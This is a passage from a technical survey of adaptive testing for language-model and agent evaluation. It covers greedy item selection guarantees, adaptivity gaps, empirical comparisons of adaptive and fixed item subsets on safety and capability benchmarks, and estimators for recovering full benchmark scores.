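These ceilings assume that every item matches the model's ability, but an evaluator has to find suitable items by some rule, usually by taking the largest expected gain at each step. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which this greedy rule is provably good. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from item e after the answers ψ. The objective is adaptive submodular if

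Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, an item's expected gain never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. If the expected gains are also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the value of the best adaptive policy with the same number of items. If it runs twice as many items as the best policy, it achieves at least 86% of that policy's value.

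The guarantee weakens gradually when the evaluator's calculations are imperfect. If every item the greedy policy chooses has at least half the largest available gain, the guarantee is still 39%. If the prior is slightly wrong, but the probability it gives every complete pattern of answers is within 10% of the true one, the guarantee falls only to 56%. That accuracy is hard to reach, because a 2% error in the probability of each answer can compound to a factor of 2.7 over fifty answers.

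Information gain does not generally satisfy adaptive submodularity. Suppose a model is equally likely to belong to any of four grades, and only the top grade passes a certain hard item. At the start, the hard item gives 0.81 bits. If the model first passes an item that only the top two grades pass, the gain from the hard item rises to 1 bit. If it fails that item, the gain falls to zero. The average is 0.5 bits, so the hard item has diminishing returns on average, as ordinary submodularity requires. Adaptive submodularity requires diminishing returns after every possible answer, but here the gain rises after a pass. Adaptive tests exploit this effect, since harder items become more useful once a model has passed easier ones.

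The increase also affects computing time, because lazy evaluation uses old gains as upper limits on current ones. Golovin and Krause found that lazy evaluation made adaptive selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster in two sensor problems with an adaptive submodular objective. For pass/fail items chosen by information gain, an old gain may be too low, so an evaluator who wants the exact greedy choice has to recalculate the gains.

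When ability fully determines every answer, a different objective restores the guarantee. The evaluator measures the prior probability of the grades that an answer rules out, instead of bits. In the example, the hard item rules out 0.375 on average at the start, and 0.25 after the pass on the easier item. Golovin and Krause prove that this objective is adaptive submodular. With pass/fail items, both this objective and information gain are highest for the item whose chance of a pass is closest to 50%. Greedy information gain therefore also has a guarantee on the number of items needed to identify the grade. The best known limit on the average number is ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best policy's average, where p_min is the probability of the least likely grade. For 1,024 equally likely grades this is a factor of 7.9, though greedy selection usually does far better.

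### Items that complement each other

Greedy selection is harder to justify when answers depend partly on luck. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) treats luck as part of the unknown. Each possibility specifies both the model's grade and the lucky or unlucky results it would get, but the evaluator only wants to know the grade. Choosing each item for its information about the grade can then require on the order of n/log n times as many items as the best policy, where n is the number of possibilities, because some items are useful only in combination.

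The earlier check of which tool interface a model uses is one of them, and a greedy evaluator skips it. Golovin and colleagues propose a rule called EC², for equivalence class edge cutting, that gets this right:

1. List the possibilities. The model is strong or weak and uses one of three interfaces, which makes six.
2. Draw a line between every two possibilities that differ in strength, which makes nine lines. Each line's weight is the product of the two probabilities, and here all the weights are equal.
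3. Run the test that is expected to remove the most weight. A result removes a line if it rules out at least one of its ends.

Trying the task through one interface removes all nine lines after a pass, which has a probability of 1/6, and three lines after a fail, so it removes four on average. Checking which interface is right always removes eight, so the rule starts with that check. Trying the task through the right interface then removes the last line.

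EC² is adaptive submodular, and the 2010 paper limited the testing it needs to 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times what the best policy needs. The revised version of *Adaptive Submodularity* gives the guarantee as a squared logarithm, which is considerably weaker. Golovin and colleagues also tested a faster approximation of EC² on experiments to identify which economic theory best describes how a person makes risky choices. It typically did better than information gain and several other standard rules.

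EC² is hard to apply to ordinary benchmark items because the list of possible answer patterns is so long. Twenty pass/fail items have about a million patterns, and luck can produce any of them at any ability, so the evaluator needs an approximation. Another way to handle complementary items is to plan the whole sequence. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) does this with dynamic programming, which can choose items with small gains early when they lead to larger gains later.

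No efficient method works well on every problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Golovin and Krause show this with treasure hunts, in which the answers to groups of items jointly encode where the treasure is. On these problems, any efficient algorithm can fall short of the best policy by a factor almost as large as the number of items. Few item pools resemble a treasure hunt, but a set of agent tasks that includes checks of the tools, the grader or the prompt format has a little of the same structure.

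### Greedy selection with noisy answers

Two later papers address when plain information gain is good enough despite the noise. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) covers persistent noise, where repeating an item gives the same wrong answer. It proves that greedy selection collects nearly as much information as possible if the noise leaves the underlying outcomes of a test sufficiently distinguishable (a condition called separability). It also gives examples in which separability is too low and the greedy rule fails to pick informative tests.

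Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, limit the number of tests instead. They assume that the evaluator can always find a test whose chance of a positive result is within δ of one half, and that noise reverses each result with probability ε. The average number of tests needed for an accurate prediction is then at most

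H(Y) / (h(½ + δ) − h(ε))

where Y is the unknown and h(p) is the entropy of a pass/fail result with probability p. Suppose there are 32 equally likely grades, which makes H(Y) 5 bits, and δ is 0.1. Without noise, greedy selection needs at most 5.1 tests on average. If noise reverses 10% of the results, the limit is 10 tests, and at 25% it is 31. At 40%, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no limit at all.

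The assumption about δ seems realistic. Greedy selection found tests with δ equal to 0.22 on a collection of bird images and 0.17 on a collection of images of other animals. The assumption about noise fits benchmark items less well. If a Rasch item is treated as a noisy check of whether the model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty, luck reverses 12% of the results when ability and difficulty are two units apart, 27% when they are one unit apart, and half when they are equal. An adaptive test chooses items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, where the noise is greatest.

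So the two theorems give little reason to trust the greedy rule in an ordinary adaptive test of a single ability. A better reason is that a Rasch item can provide at most 0.25 units of information, and a greedy test with suitable items soon gets close to that limit. The theorems are more relevant to tests of several skills, or to pools with complementary items, where there is no such limit to compare the greedy rule against.

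### Limits on the advantage

The best adaptive policy can never do worse than the best fixed battery, since it can ignore the answers. The ratio of their expected values is called the adaptivity gap. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that, under three conditions, it is at most

e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58

The value must be monotone with diminishing returns, and the items' outcomes must be independent of one another.

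Independence is plausible when the only surprise is whether a run works. Golovin and Krause study thermometers that may fail to report, where the observer learns whether each one failed before choosing the next. Benchmark runs can also fail, for instance when a server crashes. Suppose two interchangeable agent benchmarks each give 1 bit about the same skill when they work, and running both gives no more than running one. Each crashes half the time. A quiz that never crashes gives 0.25 bits about another skill, and the evaluator has time for two runs. Every fixed pair gives 0.75 bits on average. An adaptive evaluator starts with one agent benchmark. If it crashes, they run the other agent benchmark, and if it works, they run the quiz. This gives 0.875 bits on average, or 17% more. Adapting can therefore help under the Gaussian score model when runs can fail, but only within the limit of 1.58.

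Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use a coverage problem to show that the limit is exact, and an evaluator could face a similar problem. Suppose the aim is to show which of 100 tasks an agent can complete at least once. Each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the budget is 10,000 attempts. Under the best fixed plan, the agent attempts each task 100 times and completes about 63 tasks. Under an adaptive plan, the agent moves to the next task as soon as it completes one, which leaves more attempts for the remaining tasks, and it completes about 96. The ratio is 1.52 and approaches 1.58 as the numbers of tasks and attempts grow.

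Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin (2015), in *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization*, give another limit for independent outcomes with two possible values. If τ is the smallest probability of any outcome, the gap is at most 1/τ. This limit is 2 for fair coins, but 20 if some run has a 5% chance of failing. It holds for any restriction on which tests can go together, provided that the restriction doesn't depend on the outcomes. When only the number of tests is restricted, the limit of 1.58 is tighter.

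Items that measure the same ability don't meet the independence condition, since passing one raises the chance of passing another. They are independent only once the ability is known, and the test is used to estimate that ability. The limits of 1.58 and 1/τ therefore don't apply to an ordinary adaptive test.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose 1,023 items are ordered by difficulty, and a model passes every item up to some point and fails every item after it. The point is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 positions. An adaptive evaluator who runs the middle item, then keeps running the middle item of the remaining range, finds the point after exactly ten items and gains 10 bits. Any ten items fixed in advance divide the positions into only eleven groups, so they give at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. The adaptive test gains 2.9 times as much information as the best fixed battery. With twenty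 items from a pool of about a million, the ratio is 4.6, and it grows without bound as the budget and the pool increase.

The gap is even wider if the evaluator needs certainty. A fixed battery must then include all 1,023 items, because leaving one out makes the positions on either side of it indistinguishable. Golovin and Krause use the same example to prove that a fixed battery can need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as an adaptive policy, even when the objective is adaptive submodular. Adaptive submodularity makes the greedy policy competitive with other adaptive policies, but gives no such guarantee for a fixed battery.

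*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) bounds the gap without assuming independence. The bound depends on how badly the objective violates adaptive submodularity and how much the items in a fixed battery overlap. In the example with 1,023 items, ten items around the middle give almost 1 bit each on their own but only 1.1 bits together. With this much overlap, the bound allows a very large gap.

Real items are less sharp than this, which limits the advantage of adapting. Suppose a fixed battery spreads items with discrimination a evenly over a wide range of W units. Each item gives about a/W units of information on average about a model well inside the range, while a perfectly matched item gives a²/4. The fixed battery therefore needs about

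aW/4

times as many items for the same precision. With a = 2 and W = 12, this is six times as many. The multiple has no upper limit as items become sharper, which is how the example with 1,023 items arises, but for a given discrimination and range it doesn't grow with the length of the test.

A battery of Rasch items spread over the 14 units of ability in Hofmann and colleagues' HellaSwag simulation would need about 3.5 times as many items as a perfectly adapted test to reach the same precision. If the evaluator already knew the ability to within one unit either way, a battery with every item's difficulty at the middle of that range would need at most 27% more items than the adapted test.

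## Adaptive and fixed tests compared on language models

The calculations so far assume that the item parameters are known and that there are enough suitable items. Several groups have tried adaptive and fixed tests on real language models, where neither assumption quite holds. They mostly use held-out models that have already answered every item. The researchers reveal only the answers to the items that a method selects, then check the result against the full record.

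With small budgets, adaptive tests usually beat random draws, often by a wide margin. Their lead over a well-chosen fixed battery is much smaller, and on some benchmarks they have no lead.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing one adaptive rule, five ways of building a fixed subset, and random selection. In each trial, they calibrated a two-parameter response model on the reference models, then used each method to rank the ten held-out models. They compared each ranking with the one from the full benchmark, which scores models by their share of safe responses. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and averaged it over 70 to 100 random splits of the models.

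The adaptive test always ran the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate. Three of the fixed methods also used Fisher information. One, marginal Fisher, keeps adding the item that most reduces the reference models' total standard error, and a variant takes items from each quarter of the difficulty range in turn. The other two fixed methods, simplified versions of Anchor Points and DISCO, need no response model. DISCO runs the items on which the reference models disagree most.

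| Benchmark | Items run | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Best fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 (Anchor Points) | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 (two methods tie) | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 (DISCO) | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 (Anchor Points) | 0.92 |
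| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 (DISCO) | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 (difficulty quarters) | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 68 of 11,435 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 (difficulty quarters) | 0.70 |

(WMDP asks about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, so the "safe" response there is a wrong answer.)

Except for 38 and 68 items, each budget is the smallest one tried at which the adaptive test reached 0.90, so the comparison slightly favors the adaptive test. With ten models, a typical model is 1.2 places away from its true rank at a correlation of 0.91, and 2.1 places away at 0.73. So six well-chosen AIR-Bench prompts rank models much better than six random ones.

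Comparisons with the full benchmark overstate the benefit of selecting prompts carefully, because a small random sample also works well. On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues report that reaching a correlation of 0.90 takes 99.9% fewer prompts with adaptive selection (six prompts) and 99.8% fewer with a fixed subset (about a dozen). But 38 random prompts, or 0.7% of the benchmark, reach 0.93.

On three of the benchmarks, at least one fixed subset matched or beat the adaptive test at the smallest budget where the adaptive test reached 0.90. On AIR-Bench and WMDP, the adaptive test led the best fixed subset by 0.02 and 0.03. However, an evaluator doesn't know in advance which fixed method will do best. DISCO did best on Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafety but was the worst fixed method on WMDP and, with six prompts, on AIR-Bench. Marginal Fisher trailed the adaptive test by up to 0.05. The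 adaptive test's main advantage here is that it is reliably close to the best method, at least outside SafetyBench.

HarmBench is the benchmark where random selection did as well as any method based on Fisher information. Nine random prompts gave a correlation of 0.88, so the typical HarmBench prompt seems to separate the models well, which leaves little to gain from choosing prompts carefully. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the models tested differ little, which would make the benchmark easy to compress, but this seems less likely because similar models should be harder to rank.

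On SafetyBench, random selection ended up ahead of the adaptive test. With 19 questions, methods based on the response model reached about 0.71 and random selection 0.46, but random selection had caught up by 68 questions. It reached 0.90 at about 556 questions and 0.97 at more than 3,000, where the adaptive test was still at 0.82. Random questions scored with the same response model also reached 0.97, so the problem must be the questions the adaptive rule picked rather than the scoring.

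One likely cause is calibration. After setting aside ten models, Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 left to estimate the parameters of 11,435 questions. Some questions will look highly discriminating by chance, and the adaptive rule selects those first. But WMDP also had 19 reference models and did not show a similar problem. Another possible cause is that the questions that look most discriminating cover only some of SafetyBench's seven safety categories. The subset that drew from all four quarters of the difficulty range did much better at 68 questions, which fits either explanation.

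### Does the spread of discrimination predict the gain?

An item's maximum information grows with the square of its discrimination, so choosing items should help most when a few discriminate far better than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues propose checking for this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean), which anyone with a calibrated response model can compute quickly.

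The next table compares it with the adaptive test's lead over random selection at the smallest budget where the adaptive test reached 0.90. For random selection, the table uses the better of two scores, one from the plain share of safe responses and one from the response model.

| Benchmark | Spread of discrimination | Lead over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
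| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafety | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. SafetyBench, which never reached 0.90, has a spread of 0.93, which doesn't support the prediction either. Five benchmarks with different budgets are not enough to test the prediction conclusively, and Spagliardi and colleagues call the spread a rule of thumb, with HarmBench and SimpleSafety as exceptions. Still, an evaluator who had used the spread to decide where to use adaptive tests would have chosen badly among these benchmarks.

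The spread does not account for difficulty. Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafety contain many prompts so easy that they don't separate the models. DISCO avoids them by picking prompts on which models disagree, and these are the two benchmarks where it was the best fixed method.

More basically, the spread doesn't by itself justify an adaptive test. If a benchmark has fifty outstanding items, a fixed battery can include them too, so adapting helps only when the best items differ from model to model.

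Spagliardi and colleagues also use the spread to explain why random selection catches up on AIR-Bench at around 50 prompts. They say the informed methods soon run out of highly discriminating prompts, while larger random draws include more of them by chance. The first part is plausible, but 50 random prompts contain, on average, less than 1% of the benchmark's highly discriminating prompts, so random selection must be doing well mostly with ordinary ones.

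### Scoring the answers and choosing the items

A response model can help an evaluator choose informative items. It can also improve the scoring, because it gives more weight to answers on discriminating items than a plain pass rate does. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare the adaptive test with a baseline of randomly drawn items scored with the same response model.

Hofmann and colleagues used this baseline on models in training. They took between 61 and 94 checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions, from the training runs of six language models and tested them on six benchmarks. They measured validity by how well a checkpoint's score on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests similar skills. One such pair is MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They also measured how much the score fluctuates during training by adding up the sizes of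 its changes between successive checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run, so a steady climb would give a value of about 1.

| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random, plain accuracy | Random, response model | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Movement between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
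| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, the rank error falls by 8.2 places, of which 6.3 come from better scoring and only 1.9 from the choice of items. For the movement between checkpoints, scoring accounts for only 2.0 of the 13.7 and the choice of items for 11.7. An evaluator who wants to compare finished models across benchmarks could therefore get much of the benefit by rescoring a random sample, but one watching a training curve for small changes needs better-chosen items.

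Comparisons with established fixed subsets show a similar pattern. metabench, with an average of 143 items per benchmark, had a rank error of 8.7, and an adaptive test of the same length had 8.6. But the metabench scores moved about three times as much between checkpoints (17.9 against 5.5). tinyBenchmarks, with 100 items, had a rank error of 9.8, against 8.7 for the adaptive test, and its scores moved by 30.5 between checkpoints, against 6.1.

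Training runs are nearly ideal for adaptive testing, because the model starts out barely better than chance and ends up competent. When Hofmann and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo1-7B, an open language model, on 50 HellaSwag items each, the adaptive test gave easy items to early checkpoints and hard items to later ones, as in their simulation. Every test began with the same item. Starting each test from the previous checkpoint's estimated ability would probably save a few items, and with that estimate, a fixed battery for each stage of training might work nearly as well as the adaptive test.

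Some of the improvement comes from avoiding bad questions. A random draw of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test of the same length. A fixed battery of highly discriminating items should avoid mislabelled questions too.

Spagliardi and colleagues found no such benefit from scoring. With random items, the response model changed the correlation by at most 0.01 at the smaller budgets on four benchmarks and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.80 on WMDP. The two results are compatible because the studies measured success differently. Spagliardi and colleagues wanted to reproduce the ranking by plain score on the same benchmark, which the plain score of a random sample already estimates directly. Hofmann and colleagues predicted ranks on another benchmark, where giving less weight to faulty or idiosyncratic items helps.

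Both studies used at most about a hundred reference models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated on more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard and held out about a tenth of the models for testing. Their response model adds a third item parameter, the pass rate of very weak models, to allow for lucky guesses. Their adaptive test, ATLAS, picks each item at random from the five most informative and stops once it has used at least 30 items and the ability estimate is precise enough. The table gives its average error relative to estimates from the whole item pool, in units of ability, at the strictest precision setting.

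| Benchmark | ATLAS | 100 random items | Best established fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.155 (70 items) | 0.167 | 0.152 (metabench, 133 items) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.064 (48 items) | 0.103 | 0.072 (metabench, 136 items) |
| HellaSwag | 0.157 (41 items) | 0.240 | 0.198 (tinyBenchmarks, 97 items) |

If the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, random selection would need about 260 items on TruthfulQA and 230 on HellaSwag to match ATLAS's accuracy, more than five times as many as ATLAS uses. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, it would need about 116, or 1.7 times as many. The errors are in units of ability, so the random items were also scored with a response model, and ATLAS needs fewer items because of how it chooses them.

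The difference shrinks when abilities are converted back into benchmark scores. On TruthfulQA, ATLAS's estimate was off from the full-benchmark score by 2.3 percentage points with 48 questions, and random selection's was off by 2.1 with 100. ATLAS still needs fewer questions, but the reduction is closer to twofold than fivefold.

The errors also grow when the target models differ from the reference models. On ARC, the average error was 0.084 for a random tenth of the models. It was 0.091 when calibration excluded all 321 Mixtral-family models, and 0.126 for models released from May 2024 onwards when calibration used only earlier ones.

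A better response model can reduce the number of items needed without any change to the selection rule. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a language model's ability from the length of its written reasoning as well as whether its answers are right. In a test on 100 competition mathematics questions, every language model answered the same ten questions first and then those with the most Fisher information. At most test lengths, the combined response model's ability estimates were closer to its own full-test estimates than the usual response model's were to its own.

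Using reasoning length to estimate ability works because stronger models tended to reason at greater length, but it means that two models with the same answers can get different ability estimates. On the AIME25 competition questions, one Qwen model with 14 correct answers ranked above another with 15, partly because its reasoning was longer. That may be reasonable statistically, but a developer could exploit it by training a model to write more.

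### Choosing across 163 tasks

An evaluator with several benchmarks has to choose which benchmarks to use as well as which items. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that most of the thousands of models on the public leaderboard are variants of a few base models. They therefore ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, medicine and reading comprehension. In each of 20 trials, 55 models served as references and ten as targets.

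They set a harder goal than reproducing a benchmark's own ranking. The evaluator could choose items from 16 tasks and had to predict the target models' average scores on 112 other tasks, on which those models had not been tested. Their response model has three abilities, one of which affects every item. The selection rule picks the item that most reduces the total uncertainty about answers on a set of target benchmarks, so it is a coverage criterion for pass/fail items.

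The adaptive test predicted scores on the unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. This small improvement suggests that the first few items mostly measure a model's general ability, and that much of the remaining error is specific to each task. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the reference models' answers.

At every budget except the largest, choosing items adaptively gave lower errors than choosing them all at once. With 16 items, a single-ability adaptive test predicted about as well as a three-ability one, but with 128 items the three-ability test had a lower error on every task. It also beat simpler selection methods such as Anchor Points, which from about 64 items did about as well as random selection. For batteries chosen in advance, a plain regression for each task overtook the response model at 1,024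 items.

The extra abilities matter mainly for predictions across tasks. When Krumdick and colleagues limited the evaluator to one benchmark and predicted results on its unseen items, the error after 16 items was 5.5 points with three abilities and 5.4 with one. It was 6.9 with the Rasch model, which ignores discrimination, and 8.5 with a pass rate adjusted towards the reference models' average. After 128 items, all four errors were between 3.4 and 4.1 points.

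A "buggy tables" question from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard costs about 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's selection score by the average number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that the reference models had used on it. To bring the error to 7 points, random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens, the adaptive test needed 141,000, and the adaptive test with this adjustment needed 22,000. Choosing informative items thus reduced token use by a factor of nearly three, and adjusting for the tokens each item uses reduced it by another factor of six.

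Running only the cheapest items did much worse, so selection must also consider how informative each item is. The cost-aware rule dropped expensive algebra and reading questions and ran many more short ones from MMLU's miscellaneous subject. This works for predicting performance on the tasks in this collection, nearly all of which are short, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks with planning and tool use may need abilities that their items don't measure.

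### Tests of agents

Savings would matter most for long agent tasks. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test each new configuration on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. Of 574 past runs, the study used the 287 from the first 28 days for calibration and the 287 from the next 24 days as targets. The "reference models" here are earlier runs of the same agent.

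The table shows how well each method reproduced the ranking of the later runs, again measured by Spearman correlation. Both fixed subsets use a response model to help fill in the missing answers, while the random baseline uses the plain pass rate.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Fixed, clustered by past answers | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
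| 10 | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.765 | 0.446 | 0.762 |
| 50 | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.697 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.954 |
| 200 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.982 |

The Rasch version of the adaptive test did worse than random selection up to 75 questions, probably because the Rasch model treats any question with a pass rate near one half as highly informative. For repeated runs of one agent, the results of many such questions may be close to a coin flip, whatever the configuration. With a response model that also estimates each question's discrimination, the test can avoid these questions.

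The adaptive test with several abilities was the most accurate with 100 or more questions. With 200, its estimate of the full pass rate was off by an average of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.40 for the fixed subset spread over difficulty and 1.79 for random selection. But with 50 questions, the subset clustered by past answers gave a better ranking and a slightly smaller error (2.77 points against 2.81). She and Lin did not test a fixed battery chosen by the adaptive test's criterion, or random questions scored with its response model, so their results can't show how much of the adaptive test's lead with 100 or more questions comes from adapting.

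They deployed the subset of questions spread over difficulty because it was simpler to operate. It also needs little calibration. With 200 questions, its error was 1.41 points after calibration on the 14 runs from a single day and 1.40 after calibration on all 287. On 299 runs from five other families of agents, its error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random selection. The order of difficulty seems much more stable than the finer item parameters that adaptive tests rely on.

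A new agent benchmark has no past runs, and collecting them is expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of one run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, at $350 to $500. It builds on *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong and colleagues, 2025), which predicts a question's difficulty from its text. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a linear formula, fitted to questions of known difficulty, converts the list into a predicted difficulty. An evaluator can then place a new question on the difficulty scale before any model has answered it.

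For coding agents, the problem statement leaves out much of what makes a task hard. Ge and colleagues therefore also use the reference solution, the tests that check it and the state of the code repository. A language model rates each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. On four coding benchmarks, they predicted which agents would solve tasks held out of the calibration. On all four, the predictions were significantly better than those based on each agent's average success rate. That average is a weak baseline because it doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones, but beating it is enough to make a first selection of tasks better than random.

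Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The chance of success depends on

θ_model + θ_scaffold − b

where b is the difficulty of the task. If both parts are known from other pairings, their sum gives a prior for a combination that nobody has tested. They suggest testing such a pair on a small, adaptively chosen set of tasks. The better this prior is, however, the less adapting can add.

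Rough predictions of difficulty are good enough for choosing tasks. Under the Rasch model, a task whose difficulty is one unit away from the agent's ability still gives 79% of the maximum information. Errors in predicted difficulty matter more when estimating ability. If the predicted difficulties are all one unit too high, the estimated ability will also be about one unit too high, however many tasks the agent attempts. Evaluators therefore need at least some tasks with difficulties measured on real agents, even if they use predicted difficulties to select the rest.

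## Estimating a full benchmark score from a chosen subset

A benchmark score is usually the share of the benchmark's items that a model passes. An evaluator who has run only the most informative items can't use their pass rate as the score, because those items aren't typical of the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 Rasch items, a third of them at each of the difficulties −2, 0 and 2. An ideal adaptive test gives every model items that match its ability, so every model passes about half of them:

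| Ability | Easy items passed | Medium | Hard | Full benchmark | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% | 50% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% | 50% |

The raw pass rate makes the three models look equally good. This error is a bias, so running more matched items doesn't remove it. Fixed batteries of informative items have the same problem. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and warn that adaptively chosen subsets may stop representing the benchmark, in which case reliable scores depend on a suitable correction.

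### Predicting the unrun items

One repair is to fill in the missing answers with a response model. If the benchmark has N items, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and p is the predicted chance of a pass, then

score = (1/N) × (sum of y over the items run + sum of p over the items not run)

In the example, a model that passes half of the hard items has an estimated ability of 2. The response model predicts that it would pass 98% of the easy items and 88% of the medium ones, so its estimated full benchmark score is 79%. With fifty hard items, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the plain pass rate on fifty random items.

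This assumes that the response model describes the target model. Suppose the easy items are about history, and a model trained mainly on mathematics passes 80% of them instead of the 98% that the response model predicts. Its true score is 73%, but the estimate stays at about 79% no matter how many hard items the target model answers.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Another repair needs no response model. The evaluator draws items at random with unequal probabilities, and counts each answer in inverse proportion to its item's chance of selection:

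score = (1/n) Σₜ yₜ / (N qₜ)

Here n is the number of draws, yₜ is the result of the t-th draw, and qₜ is the probability the evaluator assigned to that item just before drawing it. An item half as likely to be drawn counts twice as much when it is. The estimate is right on average as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities and every item has some chance of selection. A standard adaptive test fails the second condition because it always runs the top-ranked item, so all the others have a probability of zero.

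An estimate that is right on average can still be very noisy. If the evaluator in the example takes 80% of the draws from the hard items and 10% from each of the other groups, an answer to an easy item counts eight times as much as an answer to a hard one. After fifty draws, the standard error for the strongest model is 17 points, three times that of a plain random sample.

### Correcting the predictions

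The evaluator can also combine the two repairs by starting from the predictions and using the weighted answers only to correct their errors:

score = (1/n) Σₜ [ p̄ₜ + (yₜ − pₜ) / (N qₜ) ]

where pₜ is the predicted chance of passing the t-th item drawn and p̄ₜ is the average prediction for the whole benchmark. The evaluator must make both predictions before seeing the answer. The estimate is then right on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

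With a simple random sample and one fixed set of predictions, the formula becomes

score = pass rate in the sample + (average prediction for the benchmark − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model passes 80% of a random sample. If its predicted pass rate is 74% on the sample and 70% on the whole benchmark, the sample was about four points easier than the full benchmark, so the corrected score is 76%.

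The next table gives standard errors after fifty draws for the model of ability 2, with accurate predictions:

| How the evaluator draws items | How the evaluator computes the score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | Plain pass rate | 5.8 |
| 80% from the hard items | Weighting only | 17.4 |
| 80% from the hard items | Corrected predictions | 5.8 |
| All equally likely | Corrected predictions | 5.0 |
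| In proportion to √(p(1 − p)) | Corrected predictions | 4.5 |

The rule in the last row is best for this estimator when the predictions are accurate. It draws uncertain items more often but still takes 14% of its draws from the easy ones. The predictions account for more of the improvement over a plain random sample (5.8 to 5.0) than the choice of items does (5.0 to 4.5).

When the response model is right, prediction alone has a typical error of 3.5 points, lower than any in the table. When the model is wrong, as with the history questions, prediction alone has a typical error of 7.0 points after fifty items, and the corrected estimate is hardly better at 6.9. After 500 items, the corrected estimate is off by 2.2 points and prediction alone by more than 6, so correction protects against a wrong model mainly in longer tests.

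### Active testing

Machine-learning researchers call the weighting approach active testing. They developed it for cases where running the model is cheap but people have to label each input with the right answer. A surrogate model guesses the labels, and the evaluator favours inputs where the surrogate expects the target model to do badly. Nobody needs to label the same input twice, so the evaluator draws without replacement and multiplies the t-th result by

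vₜ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) × (1/((N − t + 1)qₜ) − 1)

If every remaining item is equally likely at each draw, all the weights equal 1 and the estimate is a plain average.

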